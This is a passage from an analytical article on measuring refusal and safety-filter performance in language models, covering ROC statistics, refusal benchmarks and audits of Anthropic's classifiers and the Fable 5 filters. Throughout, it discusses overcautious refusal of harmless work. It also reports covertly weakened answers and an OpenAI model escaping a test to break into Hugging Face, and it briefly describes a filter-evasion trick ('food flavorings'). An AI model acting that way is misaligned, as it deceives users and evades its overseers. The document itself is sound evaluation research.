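One language-model judge isn't enough either. According to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, the standard deviation of an AUROC across judges can reach 0.04, which makes the 95% interval about ±0.08, as large as many reported differences between scores. Averaging the AUROCs computed with four different judges halves the standard deviation, and using more than about ten judges adds little. Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the judges share. For some tasks, an exact check, such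 as running a program's tests, avoids the problem.

It can also be hard to judge whether a model has *refused*. A filter can record its own refusals, but when a model declines in words, a person or a classifier has to recognise the refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activity in 11 ways. Each raised refusal rates in much the same way, but the wording differed. Some refusals cited a policy, some asked for missing context, and others deflected the question. Joad and colleagues labelled the responses with WildGuard, a classifier that recognises refusals, and checked its labels by hand.

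A list of stock phrases could easily mislabel such responses. Suppose it catches every refusal that cites a policy but only half of the deflections. If two versions of a model each refuse 10% of harmless requests, one by citing policy and the other by deflecting, their measured rates would be 10% and 5%. Relabelling Llama 2's responses with Llama Guard showed that changing the judge can even change which uncertainty score looks best.

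The two axes of a ROC plot may also rely on different judges. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) used a phrase list to count refusals of harmless prompts, but a version of Llama Guard to decide whether attacks had succeeded. Llama Guard counts a harmless reply as a failed attack even if the reply contains no refusal, so the two rates measure different behaviours and would not form a proper operating point.

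### How many good and bad outputs a test needs

Even with perfect labels, a small test set leaves the curve uncertain. The precision of the removal rate depends on the number of bad outputs, and the precision of the false-refusal rate depends on the number of good ones. The table shows exact 95% intervals for a filter whose threshold was fixed in advance, with measured rates of 75% for removal and 10% for false refusal.

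| Test set | Interval for the removal rate | Interval for the false-refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 bad, 800 good | 68–81% | 8–12% |
| 20 bad, 980 good | 51–91% | 8–12% |
| 2,000 bad, 50 good | 73–77% | 3–22% |

A random sample of ordinary traffic tends to look like the middle row, because few responses are bad. A set of attacks with a few harmless prompts looks like the bottom row. The total number of outputs is a poor guide to precision in either case.

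Nguyen and colleagues' results have the same imbalance. After one kind of safety training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 59.6% of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous (interval 54.0% to 65.2%). Of 2,000 adversarial prompts, 47.8% succeeded (interval 45.6% to 49.9%). The second interval is a little more than a third as wide because it comes from eight times as many prompts, and precision grows with the square root of the sample size.

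These intervals assume a fixed threshold. If a researcher instead looks up the removal rate at a false-refusal rate of 1%, the threshold depends on the sample. For the two bell curves used earlier, centred on 0 for good responses and 2 for bad ones, the true removal rate at 1% is 37%. With 500 good responses, the researcher picks a threshold that refuses five of them. The 95% interval for the true false-refusal rate at that threshold runs from 0.3% to 2.3%, which corresponds to removal rates from 24% to 50%, however many bad responses the researcher collects.

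*Bootstrapping* accounts for both kinds of uncertainty. The researcher draws a new set of good responses and a new set of bad ones from the originals, with repeats allowed, and rebuilds the curve. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the removal rates at a 1% false-refusal rate form an approximate interval. If several responses came from the same conversation, the researcher should draw whole conversations, because those responses are not independent. A band that contains the entire curve with 95% confidence has to be wider than the interval at a single false-refusal rate.

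A researcher comparing two filters on the same responses should compute the difference between their removal rates in every round. The same responses may be easy or hard for both filters, and then the difference is more certain than either rate. Overlapping intervals therefore don't prove that the filters are equally good.

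## Audits that compare released models by their refusal rates

An auditor of a released chatbot usually can't see its scores or change its threshold. The auditor can only send it good and bad requests and count the refusals. This produces one removal rate and one false-refusal rate, which together give a single point on the ROC plane instead of a curve.

### What one operating point can show

Suppose a model refuses 75% of bad requests and 10% of good ones. As with tied scores, a developer could reach any point on the straight lines from this point to the bottom left and top right corners of the ROC plot by overriding some of the model's decisions at random. The removal rate would be 77.8% at a false-refusal rate of 20%, and 37.5% at a false-refusal rate of 5%.

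The model's real curve may lie well above these lines. If the curve never gets steeper from left to right, it can't rise above the extension of either line. At a false-refusal rate of 5%, the removal rate could then be anywhere from 37.5% to 73.6%, and at 20% anywhere from 77.8% to 100%.

A single point for each model is still enough to rank some pairs of models. The model above is better than one that refuses 70% of bad requests and 20% of good ones. It is also better than one that refuses 77% and 20%, because if it refused extra requests at random until it reached 20% of good ones, it would refuse 77.8% of bad ones. But these rates are not enough to rank it against a model that refuses 85% and 20%, since both points could lie on the same ROC curve.

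### Unanswerable and flawed questions

Kirichenko and colleagues ran 20 models on AbstentionBench, whose 20 datasets include both unanswerable and answerable questions. The refusal rate ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. The average rate barely changed with size among the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

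Arora and colleagues focus on the removal rate and leave out the false-refusal rate. They found generally high precision, but precision depends on the base rate, and 44.7% of the 8,220 prompts in their AbstentionBench sample were unanswerable. With that mix, a removal rate of 60% and a precision of 90% imply a false-refusal rate of 5.4%. If only 5% of a service's questions were unanswerable, a model with the same removal and false-refusal rates would have a precision of 37%.

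Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the models they came from. The reasoning models' removal rate was 24% lower on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions, which such training is meant to help with. The researchers made some of these questions unanswerable by deleting all the text before the final question, and the reasoning models often invented the missing information.

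A lower refusal rate can mean that a model has become worse at recognising unanswerable questions, or just more willing to answer everything. Greater willingness seems to be at least part of the cause. The models expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers, so they often noted a problem and answered anyway. Precision fell when the automatic judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, so some of those doubts were about answerable questions.

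*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested over 30 models on questions that come with a source passage. Its 1,600 test cases started from 100 questions that all the leading models in the study had answered correctly. Language models then damaged the question or the passage in one of 176 ways, for example by adding a second, conflicting revenue figure. The question can still be answered if the damage is mild, but the model should refuse if it is more severe.

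GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered. An audit that reported only missed refusals would have ranked it near the top. The 60% figure was measured on mildly damaged questions, so GPT-4o's false-refusal rate on ordinary questions is probably much lower.

Muhamed and colleagues also checked whether models gave the right reason for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, refusing and giving the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. On a version of the test with several documents per question, it scored 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek R1, scored 47.4%. When a refusal counted only if the stated reason was correct, size did matter for Llama 3.1, whose 70-billion-parameter version scored 3.1 times as high as the 8-billion one.

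*EarthRecord* (2026) tests recent models on questions about changes in land use, which the models answer by examining satellite images with software tools. A model can always reply that the evidence is insufficient, and this is the correct reply to twelve of the questions. Each model tried those twelve questions three times. Ten models gave the correct reply in at least 30 of the 36 attempts, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 5.

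Some models with high removal rates also refused many answerable questions. The table shows results for 41 questions that require a map, again with three attempts each.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 88 | 25 | 10 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 27 | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61 | 5 | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 1 | 72 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 35 | 6 | 82 |

GPT-6 Astra was right in 98% of the attempts it answered, compared with 78% for GPT-6 Sol, but Astra gave far fewer right answers in total. Its refusals also seem to have had little to do with the evidence. It and the two GPT-6.1 models typically made five to ten tool calls when they answered questions of this general type, but only two or three when they refused, and in most refusals they had not looked at an image.

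The table doesn't show how many of the refused questions each model would have got right. If GPT-6.1 Sol could have matched GPT-6 Sol's 88 right answers, it withheld 27 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Its removal rate for wrong answers would then be 86% and its false-refusal rate 31%. But another model's success is weak evidence of what GPT-6.1 Sol would have got right. Opus 5.5 was right every time on 6 of the 19 questions that GPT-6.1 Sol always refused, but GPT-6.1 Sol might have got those 6 wrong.

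The wording of unanswerable questions can also reveal that they are unanswerable, as it did on SelfAware. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) avoids this by using each multiple-choice question twice, once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. The question is identical in both versions, so a model can't tell from its wording whether to refuse.

### The Refusal Index

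An auditor can find out how a model would have answered a question it refused by making it answer. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with the Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing each question and its chance of getting that question wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

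Measuring it takes two passes:

1. Ask every question and allow the model to refuse.
2. Ask the refused questions again, with instructions that the model must answer.

Every question then belongs to one of four groups, according to whether the model refused it and whether its answer was wrong. Suppose a model refuses 500 of 1,000 questions in the first pass and gets 167 of the other 500 wrong. In the second pass, it answers the 500 questions it refused and gets 333 wrong. Across both passes it gets 500 questions wrong, and it had refused 333 of them, so the removal rate is 333/500, or 67%. It gets the other 500 right, and it had refused 167 of those, so the false-refusal rate is 167/500, or 33%.

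The four counts describe one operating point. To compute the index from them, Pan and colleagues assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for refusal and one for error, which follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model refuses if the refusal score is above one cut-off, and it is wrong if the error score is above another. The best fit to the four counts in this example is ρ = 0.5. The index is (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2), or 0.48.

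Once ρ is known, the same assumption gives the result for every other refusal rate. The last column shows a model that refuses at random.

| Questions refused | Right answers shown | Removal rate | False-refusal rate | Right answers shown, random refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 500 | 0% | 0% | 500 |
| 200 | 456 | 31% | 9% | 400 |
| 500 | 333 | 67% | 33% | 250 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

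Pan and colleagues plot the share of all questions answered correctly against the refusal rate, and call the result an accuracy–refusal curve. This curve can never rise, because refusing a question cannot add a right answer. An accuracy–rejection curve instead plots right answers as a share of the answers shown, so here it would rise from 50% to 57% and then 67%.

The index can compare a model that refuses often with one that refuses rarely. If another model refused 200 questions, 156 of which it would have got wrong, its index would also be 0.48, despite its much lower refusal rate. The two models would choose what to refuse equally well but use different thresholds.

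The comparison is only as accurate as the assumed shape of the curve. A real model might refuse its worst errors very reliably but choose its other refusals almost at random. Its index would then depend on the refusal rate at which the auditor measured it.

Pan and colleagues tested how much the index varies with a model's caution by giving models four system prompts that encouraged different amounts of it. On average, the standard deviation of the index was 8% of its mean, compared with 29% for the refusal rate and 19% for accuracy on the questions answered. They also sampled 100 responses to each question and used the share of refusals as a score. The index, which needs only two passes, had a correlation of 0.85 with the AUROC of this score.

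A prompt may also add refusals that have little to do with how well the model would have answered. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) added an example of an unanswerable question to the prompts of 13 models. The models then refused 272 times on answerable questions they had answered before. Their earlier answers to these questions had an average quality score of 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for the questions they still answered, a difference that could be due to chance.

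Pan and colleagues tested 16 models and found that the developer mattered more to a model's index than size or accuracy did. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest indices on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models had lower indices than their accuracy would predict. Accuracy explained only 23.5% of the variation in the index. The study included few models from each developer, and all of them are now old, so it is weak evidence about current products.

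Five open models had an average index of 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia. The average fell to 0.24 when half the questions came with passages that contradicted themselves, and to 0.32 when half came with passages that lacked the answer.

The index also ranks models less consistently than accuracy does. Across eight tests, the index scored 0.47 for consistency and accuracy scored 0.87, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and random rankings would score 0.25. Pan and colleagues emphasise that the index did best after they removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate from every measure. An auditor who ranks models by the index on one test should still expect a different order on another.

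### Does a flat pattern mean there is no trade-off?

Safety audits usually report the share of harmless requests refused and the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe response. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measures both rates for 21 open models and concludes that a model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts carries essentially no information about its weakness to harmful ones. On OR-Bench, the correlation between the two rates across models was −0.032.

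| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Much of the flatness comes from Airavata, a model built for Hindi, which refused nearly four times as many harmless prompts as any other model. Without it, the correlation between the published rates is −0.40. With 20 models, a correlation that strong could be due to chance (*p* is about 0.08), but it is hardly evidence of independence.

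The harm labels are also unreliable. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, which agreed closely on refusals (a correlation of 0.99) but not on unsafe responses (0.36). If both judges made equally large random errors, the measured correlation between the refusal rate and the unsafe-response rate would be only about 60% as strong as the true one.

But even a perfectly measured correlation of zero would not show that a developer can reduce one error without increasing the other. The table describes four invented models. In each, the scores of good and bad requests follow two bell curves, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the separation is the distance between their centres. The last two columns show the effect of lowering each model's threshold by half a standard deviation.

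| Model | Separation | False refusals | Bad requests missed | False refusals, lower threshold | Bad requests missed, lower threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 7% | 7% | 16% | 2% |
| B | 2 | 7% | 31% | 16% | 16% |
| C | 2 | 31% | 7% | 50% | 2% |
| D | 1 | 31% | 31% | 50% | 16% |

The four original points form a square, so the correlation between the two error rates is zero, even though each model can miss fewer bad requests only by refusing more good ones. A is better than D at telling the requests apart, so both of its error rates are lower. This offsets the difference between B and C, which have the same curve but different thresholds.

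Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, found a similar pattern in real models. They put 72 models in control of a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm. They also rewrote each instruction as a harmless one of similar length and structure. The rank correlation between ethical violations and false refusals was −0.10 across all the models, but it was −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models.

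Models from the same developer probably differ less in how well they recognise harm, so differences in threshold are easier to see. The evidence is only suggestive, because each group is small and Nakao and Takemoto singled out these two families after noticing the pattern. Versions of Claude also differ in more than their thresholds.

Changing a single model's prompt is a more direct test, though a prompt can change more than the threshold. Nakao and Takemoto added reminders to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 least safe models. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. False refusals rose in nine models, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, refused 7.0% of harmless instructions without the reminder and 96.3% with it, but still committed violations on more than 70% of the harmful ones. Changing the threshold on a useful score could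 not produce that result, so the reminder must have affected how the model treated the two kinds of instruction.

A strong correlation across models does not mean that reducing one kind of error must increase the other. Muhamed and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between false and missed refusals, and wrote that models must be either too cautious or not cautious enough. An audit of only models B and C would find a correlation of −1, although model A shows that a better model can reduce both errors. Muhamed and colleagues also found evidence of this in the OLMo models, where the later of two training stages had better refusal accuracy at every size and better answer accuracy at every size except one.

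### Ranking models on biology prompts

In *RefusalBench*, which shares its title with a separate work, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on requests for help with protein design. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts, with each set requesting the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a "dual-use" target such as a toxin on the US government's list of controlled agents. They counted refusals of the harmless version as false and refusals of the dual-use version as correct, and ranked the models by Youden's J, the correct-refusal rate minus the false-refusal rate.

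They also wrote 15 openly dangerous prompts and calculated J again with these in place of the dual-use ones.

| Model | All three versions refused | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | J, dual-use | J, openly dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
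| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2.7% | 0.4% | 6.8% | 0.06 | 0.89 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts, but it hardly distinguished between harmless and dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest J but ranked seventh by refusal rate.

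J can also rank models in an order that the data don't support. Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.5, for example, could be two points on one curve. If 1% of requests were dangerous, the Opus 4.5 point would be the better choice only if answering a dangerous request were more than about 160 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. J can't determine which point is better because it assumes a fixed ratio between those two harms. Grok 4.20 is clearly better than Kimi K2.6 on these prompts, however, because adding random refusals to Grok 4.20 until it refused 91.5% of harmless prompts would raise its dual-use refusals to 98.4%. The same calculation puts it ahead of GPT-5.5.

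The ranking also depends on which prompts a model ought to refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview moves from near the bottom to near the top when the openly dangerous prompts replace the dual-use ones. The dual-use prompts have a legitimate research purpose. One is a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be useful in a treatment or a test for the toxin. If models should answer such requests, Gemini is right to answer them and Grok's refusals are errors.

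Counting only refusals also hides how much help a model gives when it doesn't refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave partial help with caveats in 64% of its responses to dual-use prompts, while Llama 3.3 70B complied fully in 98%. Neither refused often, but a user who wanted to misuse the responses might get much less help from Gemini.

Weidener and colleagues describe the change from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 as a loss of calibration, since J fell from 0.67 to 0.23. A lower threshold on an unchanged score would have the same effect, because Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt and any further refusals could only lower J. The results for individual prompts fit this explanation well. By majority vote over five trials, Opus 4.7 refused every prompt that Opus 4.6 had refused and 23 more, 21 of them harmless. A less accurate score would probably have reversed some of the earlier refusals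 too.

Opus 4.7 refused 77% of harmless requests, and Opus 4.5 refused 33%. The effect on a biologist is the same whether the cause is a lower threshold or a worse score, but Anthropic's remedy would differ, since raising a threshold is much easier than building a better score. The audit can't isolate the model itself because it measured everything behind Anthropic's interface. On the 15 openly dangerous prompts, a content filter produced all the refusals from Anthropic's models.

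## What filters in public use show

An auditor writes the test requests and so knows which ones a model should refuse. A developer who filters live traffic has millions of real but unlabeled requests. The developer can count how many the filter flags, but someone would have to read the requests to find out how many of the flagged ones were harmless or how many harmful ones got through.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

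Anthropic introduced *Constitutional Classifiers* in February 2025 to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and forbid. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a revised version of the classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, so it stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. NeuronFeed adds that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant and was measured on 5,000 conversations, which makes it 19 extra refusals.

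The revised version checked requests and responses separately, which attackers learned to exploit. For example, they could tell the model to call chemicals "food flavorings" so that the response looked harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that checks each response together with the request. A probe on the model's hidden states scores every exchange, and a slower language-model classifier checks the ones with high scores. Starting in December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

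The table compares the successor with three other designs that the researchers tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack method that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost | Live queries flagged | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate checks (older design) | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for both sides | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
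| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The 87% drop that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares two different measures. The 0.38% is an increase over the model's own refusals in a small sample, while the 0.05% is the share of a month's queries that the filter flagged. In the table, the older design flagged 0.073% of queries and the final one flagged 0.050%, a drop of 32%. Two of the other designs flagged fewer queries than the final one, whose clearest advantage is that it uses little computing power.

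The vulnerability counts are not removal rates, because the number of attempts depends on how hard the testers worked and what they tried. The counts are also small. If the final system were as vulnerable as the older design, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding no more than one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Nobody found an attack on the final system that worked on all eight questions. Nobody in the paid testing programme found one for the third design either, but outside experts using automated tools did.

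The researchers set the thresholds of the first two designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, these designs flagged 0.073% and 0.038%. WildChat therefore gave only a rough estimate of the rate in practice, and the error was larger for the second design.

### What the flagged share reveals

Anthropic's post calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of *all* queries. That share is the rejection rate, *r* = *bT* + (1 − *b*)*F* from the conversion formulas. Since *bT* can't be negative, the false-refusal rate *F* is at most *r*/(1 − *b*). Suppose the filter flags 500 of a million queries, and 100 of the million are bad. The table shows three possibilities.

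| Bad queries flagged | Good queries flagged | Removal rate | False-refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 500 | 0% | 0.050% |
| 50 | 450 | 50% | 0.045% |
| 100 | 400 | 100% | 0.040% |

The false-refusal rate must be between 0.04% and 0.05%, but the removal rate could be anything. A filter that flagged 500 queries at random would flag almost the same share as one that caught every query it should and wrongly flagged 400 others.

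The flagged share is close to the false-refusal rate only if bad queries are much rarer than flagged ones. If 1,000 of the million queries were bad, the 500 flagged queries could all be bad or all be good, so the false-refusal rate could be anywhere from 0% to 0.05%. The filter could then remove at most half of the bad queries.

Missed cases don't appear in these counts, because the developer's records don't distinguish a successful attack from an ordinary conversation. Labelling a random sample of unflagged queries would find some, but slowly. If one query in 10,000 is bad and the filter misses half of the bad ones, reviewers have to read about 20,000 queries to find one miss. They could instead read queries that scored just below the threshold, but they would then overlook attacks that scored far below it.

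### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with much broader filters. These cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's responses. A flagged request goes to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said it had tuned the filters conservatively and they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

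Many of these flags are deliberate. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The filter blocks high-risk work such as penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system to find its weaknesses, because it can't verify that a user is authorised to do it. It also blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests as a safety margin. A block that a penetration tester would count as a false refusal is correct under Anthropic's label.

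Evidence about the removal rate came from tests. Before launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal attack, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one. Soon after launch, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. That rate applies only to this technique, and attackers can try others.

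Anthropic has revised the filters several times. The later figures appear in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) and *Made with Fable 5.1*, and in Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| Revision | Change in flags | Anthropic's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 30, 2026 | More on routine coding and debugging | The new classifier blocks the reported attack |
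| August 7, 2026 | About 85% fewer in biology | Rewritten rules allow more harmless questions |
| Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer in cybersecurity per coding session | The filter is more precise, and users may now look for vulnerabilities |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | About 55% fewer than Fable 5.1 | The safeguards are as robust as before |

Flags can drop because the score has improved or because the developer has raised the threshold. In the earlier example with two bell curves, raising the threshold to cut false refusals from 5% to 2% also cuts the removal rate from 64% to 48%. If bad requests are rare, the flagged share falls by about 60%, but that figure doesn't show that the filter now removes fewer of the bad requests.

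Changing the definition of what should be blocked also reduces flags. Some of the drop with Fable 5.1 came from Anthropic permitting a kind of request it had previously chosen to block. The announcement describes the 60% drop as fewer false positives in one place and fewer interventions in another, but an intervention that was correct under the old rules was not a false positive. For Fable 5.2, Pogorelec reports Anthropic's assurance about robustness but no removal rate.

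Comparable figures from other developers are scarce. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI also uses two stages, a fast classifier that detects sensitive topics and a slower one that examines the flagged cases. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares how often filters triggered on FrontierBench, a set of difficult tasks. The rate fell from 42% to 5% with Anthropic's Opus 5, which has narrower cybersecurity filters than Fable 5, while the filters on OpenAI's Sol never triggered. Sol's filters may have a better score, a higher threshold or a narrower definition of harm, but the flag rates can't show which.

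### From messages to sessions

The 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers is a share of queries, and the 5% for Fable 5 is a share of sessions. A session with many messages gives the filter many chances to make a mistake. If each harmless message has a 0.5% chance of a false refusal and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a 20-message session is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%.

In practice, errors are correlated within a session. Someone debugging a login system may send 20 messages about passwords, and a filter that flags one of them is likely to flag others. A filter that takes the whole conversation as input also processes the same suspicious phrase again with every new message. If sessions have 20 messages and the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of messages, the share of sessions affected can range from 0.5%, if it flags every message in those sessions, to 10%, if it never flags more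 than one message per session.

Converting a rate per session to a rate per message is just as imprecise. If every Fable 5 session had 20 messages, flags in 5% of sessions could mean that anywhere from 0.25% to 5% of messages were flagged. The hundredfold gap between Fable 5 and Constitutional Classifiers could therefore be only fivefold per message, and some of that would come from the wider range of topics.

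Heloir Yan objects in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that 5% is comfortable for a chat but not for an eight-hour job that a model does alone. If a 20-message session has a 5% chance of a flag, a job with 200 similar messages has a 40% chance, again assuming independence. An average over sessions of all lengths gives little idea of the risk for the longest ones.

### Who gets the false refusals

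Outside evaluators found flag rates well above 5% when they tested Fable 5. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects their results.

| Test | Share flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (ten varied tests) | about 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks) | about 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI | nearly 100% |

These rates are consistent with Anthropic's figure, because most users don't ask about biology or computer security. If biologists accounted for 1% of sessions and the filter flagged every one of those sessions, they would add only one percentage point to the average.

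An overall score can hide a large drop on one benchmark. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead of letting Opus 4.8 answer, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The filter must therefore have flagged at least 37.6% of those questions.

An average improvement can also leave some users no better off. The August revision cut biology flags by 85%, mostly by allowing everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a model with weaker biology skills, by then Opus 5, so a virologist may have seen no improvement. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

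*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. That is the smallest published share, but it caused one of the largest protests. If AI researchers sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all of the weakened answers, 30% of their requests would be affected.

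Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it explained that a visible filter has to be more robust because attackers can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. But users can't report a false refusal they don't know about, so hiding the filter also removes a way of finding its mistakes.

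Refusals can also hinder security teams. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, and switching to GLM-5.2, an open model with fewer restrictions, delayed the investigation. Bianco, who works for Cisco's security research group, advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep another model ready.

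Anthropic responds to such complaints mainly by giving approved professionals looser filters. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes the Cyber Verification Program, and a similar programme covers the life sciences. These programmes identify professionals through applications and in effect set a separate threshold for each group. Mowshowitz was surprised that Hugging Face apparently had no such exemption. But approval takes time, so a team that applies after an attack has begun may get it too late.

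Individual complaints can show that a filter makes a certain kind of mistake. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* cites a report of a refusal in a session where the user had typed only "hello!", and another about a security architect's résumé. (Despite the headline, Anthropic's figure covers all flags, not just greetings.) If a developer can reproduce the "hello!" refusal, that one case is enough to show that the filter can flag a harmless message.

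Complaints can't establish a false-refusal rate, because people with a problem are more likely to write in than people without one, and many who have a problem never report it. A rise in complaints may also reflect more users or more publicity. Complaints can't establish the removal rate either, because an attacker who gets past a filter has no reason to report it.

Rentier Digital reports that the BridgeMind project reran its coding tests the day after Fable 5 returned in July, and that the filter sent 9 of 12 debugging tasks to Opus 4.8. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is 43% to 95%, so the result is good evidence of a serious problem on tasks like these, and it agrees with Anthropic's own warning. It isn't an estimate for debugging in general, because BridgeMind chose the tasks and all of them used one programming language.

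### Alternatives to outright refusal

A filter can refuse a flagged request or pass it to a weaker model, another classifier or a person. The choice affects how bad a false alarm is, and therefore which threshold is best.

The cost rule for setting a threshold is to flag a request when the probability that it is bad exceeds *c*/(*c* + *h*), where *c* is the cost of flagging a good request and *h* is the harm avoided by flagging a bad one. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs 1 unit and an unblocked harmful response costs 99. These costs and the others in the table are invented.

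| What happens to a flagged request | Cost if it was good | Harm avoided if it was bad | Flag if the probability exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outright refusal | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Human review | 0.5 | 98.5 | 0.5% |
| Answer from a weaker model | 0.1 | 66 | 0.15% |
| Second automatic check | 0.011 | 89 | 0.01% |

Using the weaker model avoids only 66 units of harm because it still gives an attacker some help. Even so, the developer should flag requests at a much lower probability than if the filter refused them outright. A filter that passes flagged requests to a weaker model should therefore flag a larger share of requests than one that refuses them, even if both use the same score.

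Passing flagged questions to a weaker model can greatly reduce the harm of a false alarm. In the Vals AI results, letting Opus 4.8 answer the flagged questions raised the GPQA Diamond score by almost 38 percentage points. The harm is greater for someone who needs abilities that only the stronger model has, such as a biologist designing a drug. It also depends on the product. At launch, Anthropic's own apps passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8 automatically, while developers using Fable 5 through its API got a refusal unless they arranged a fallback.

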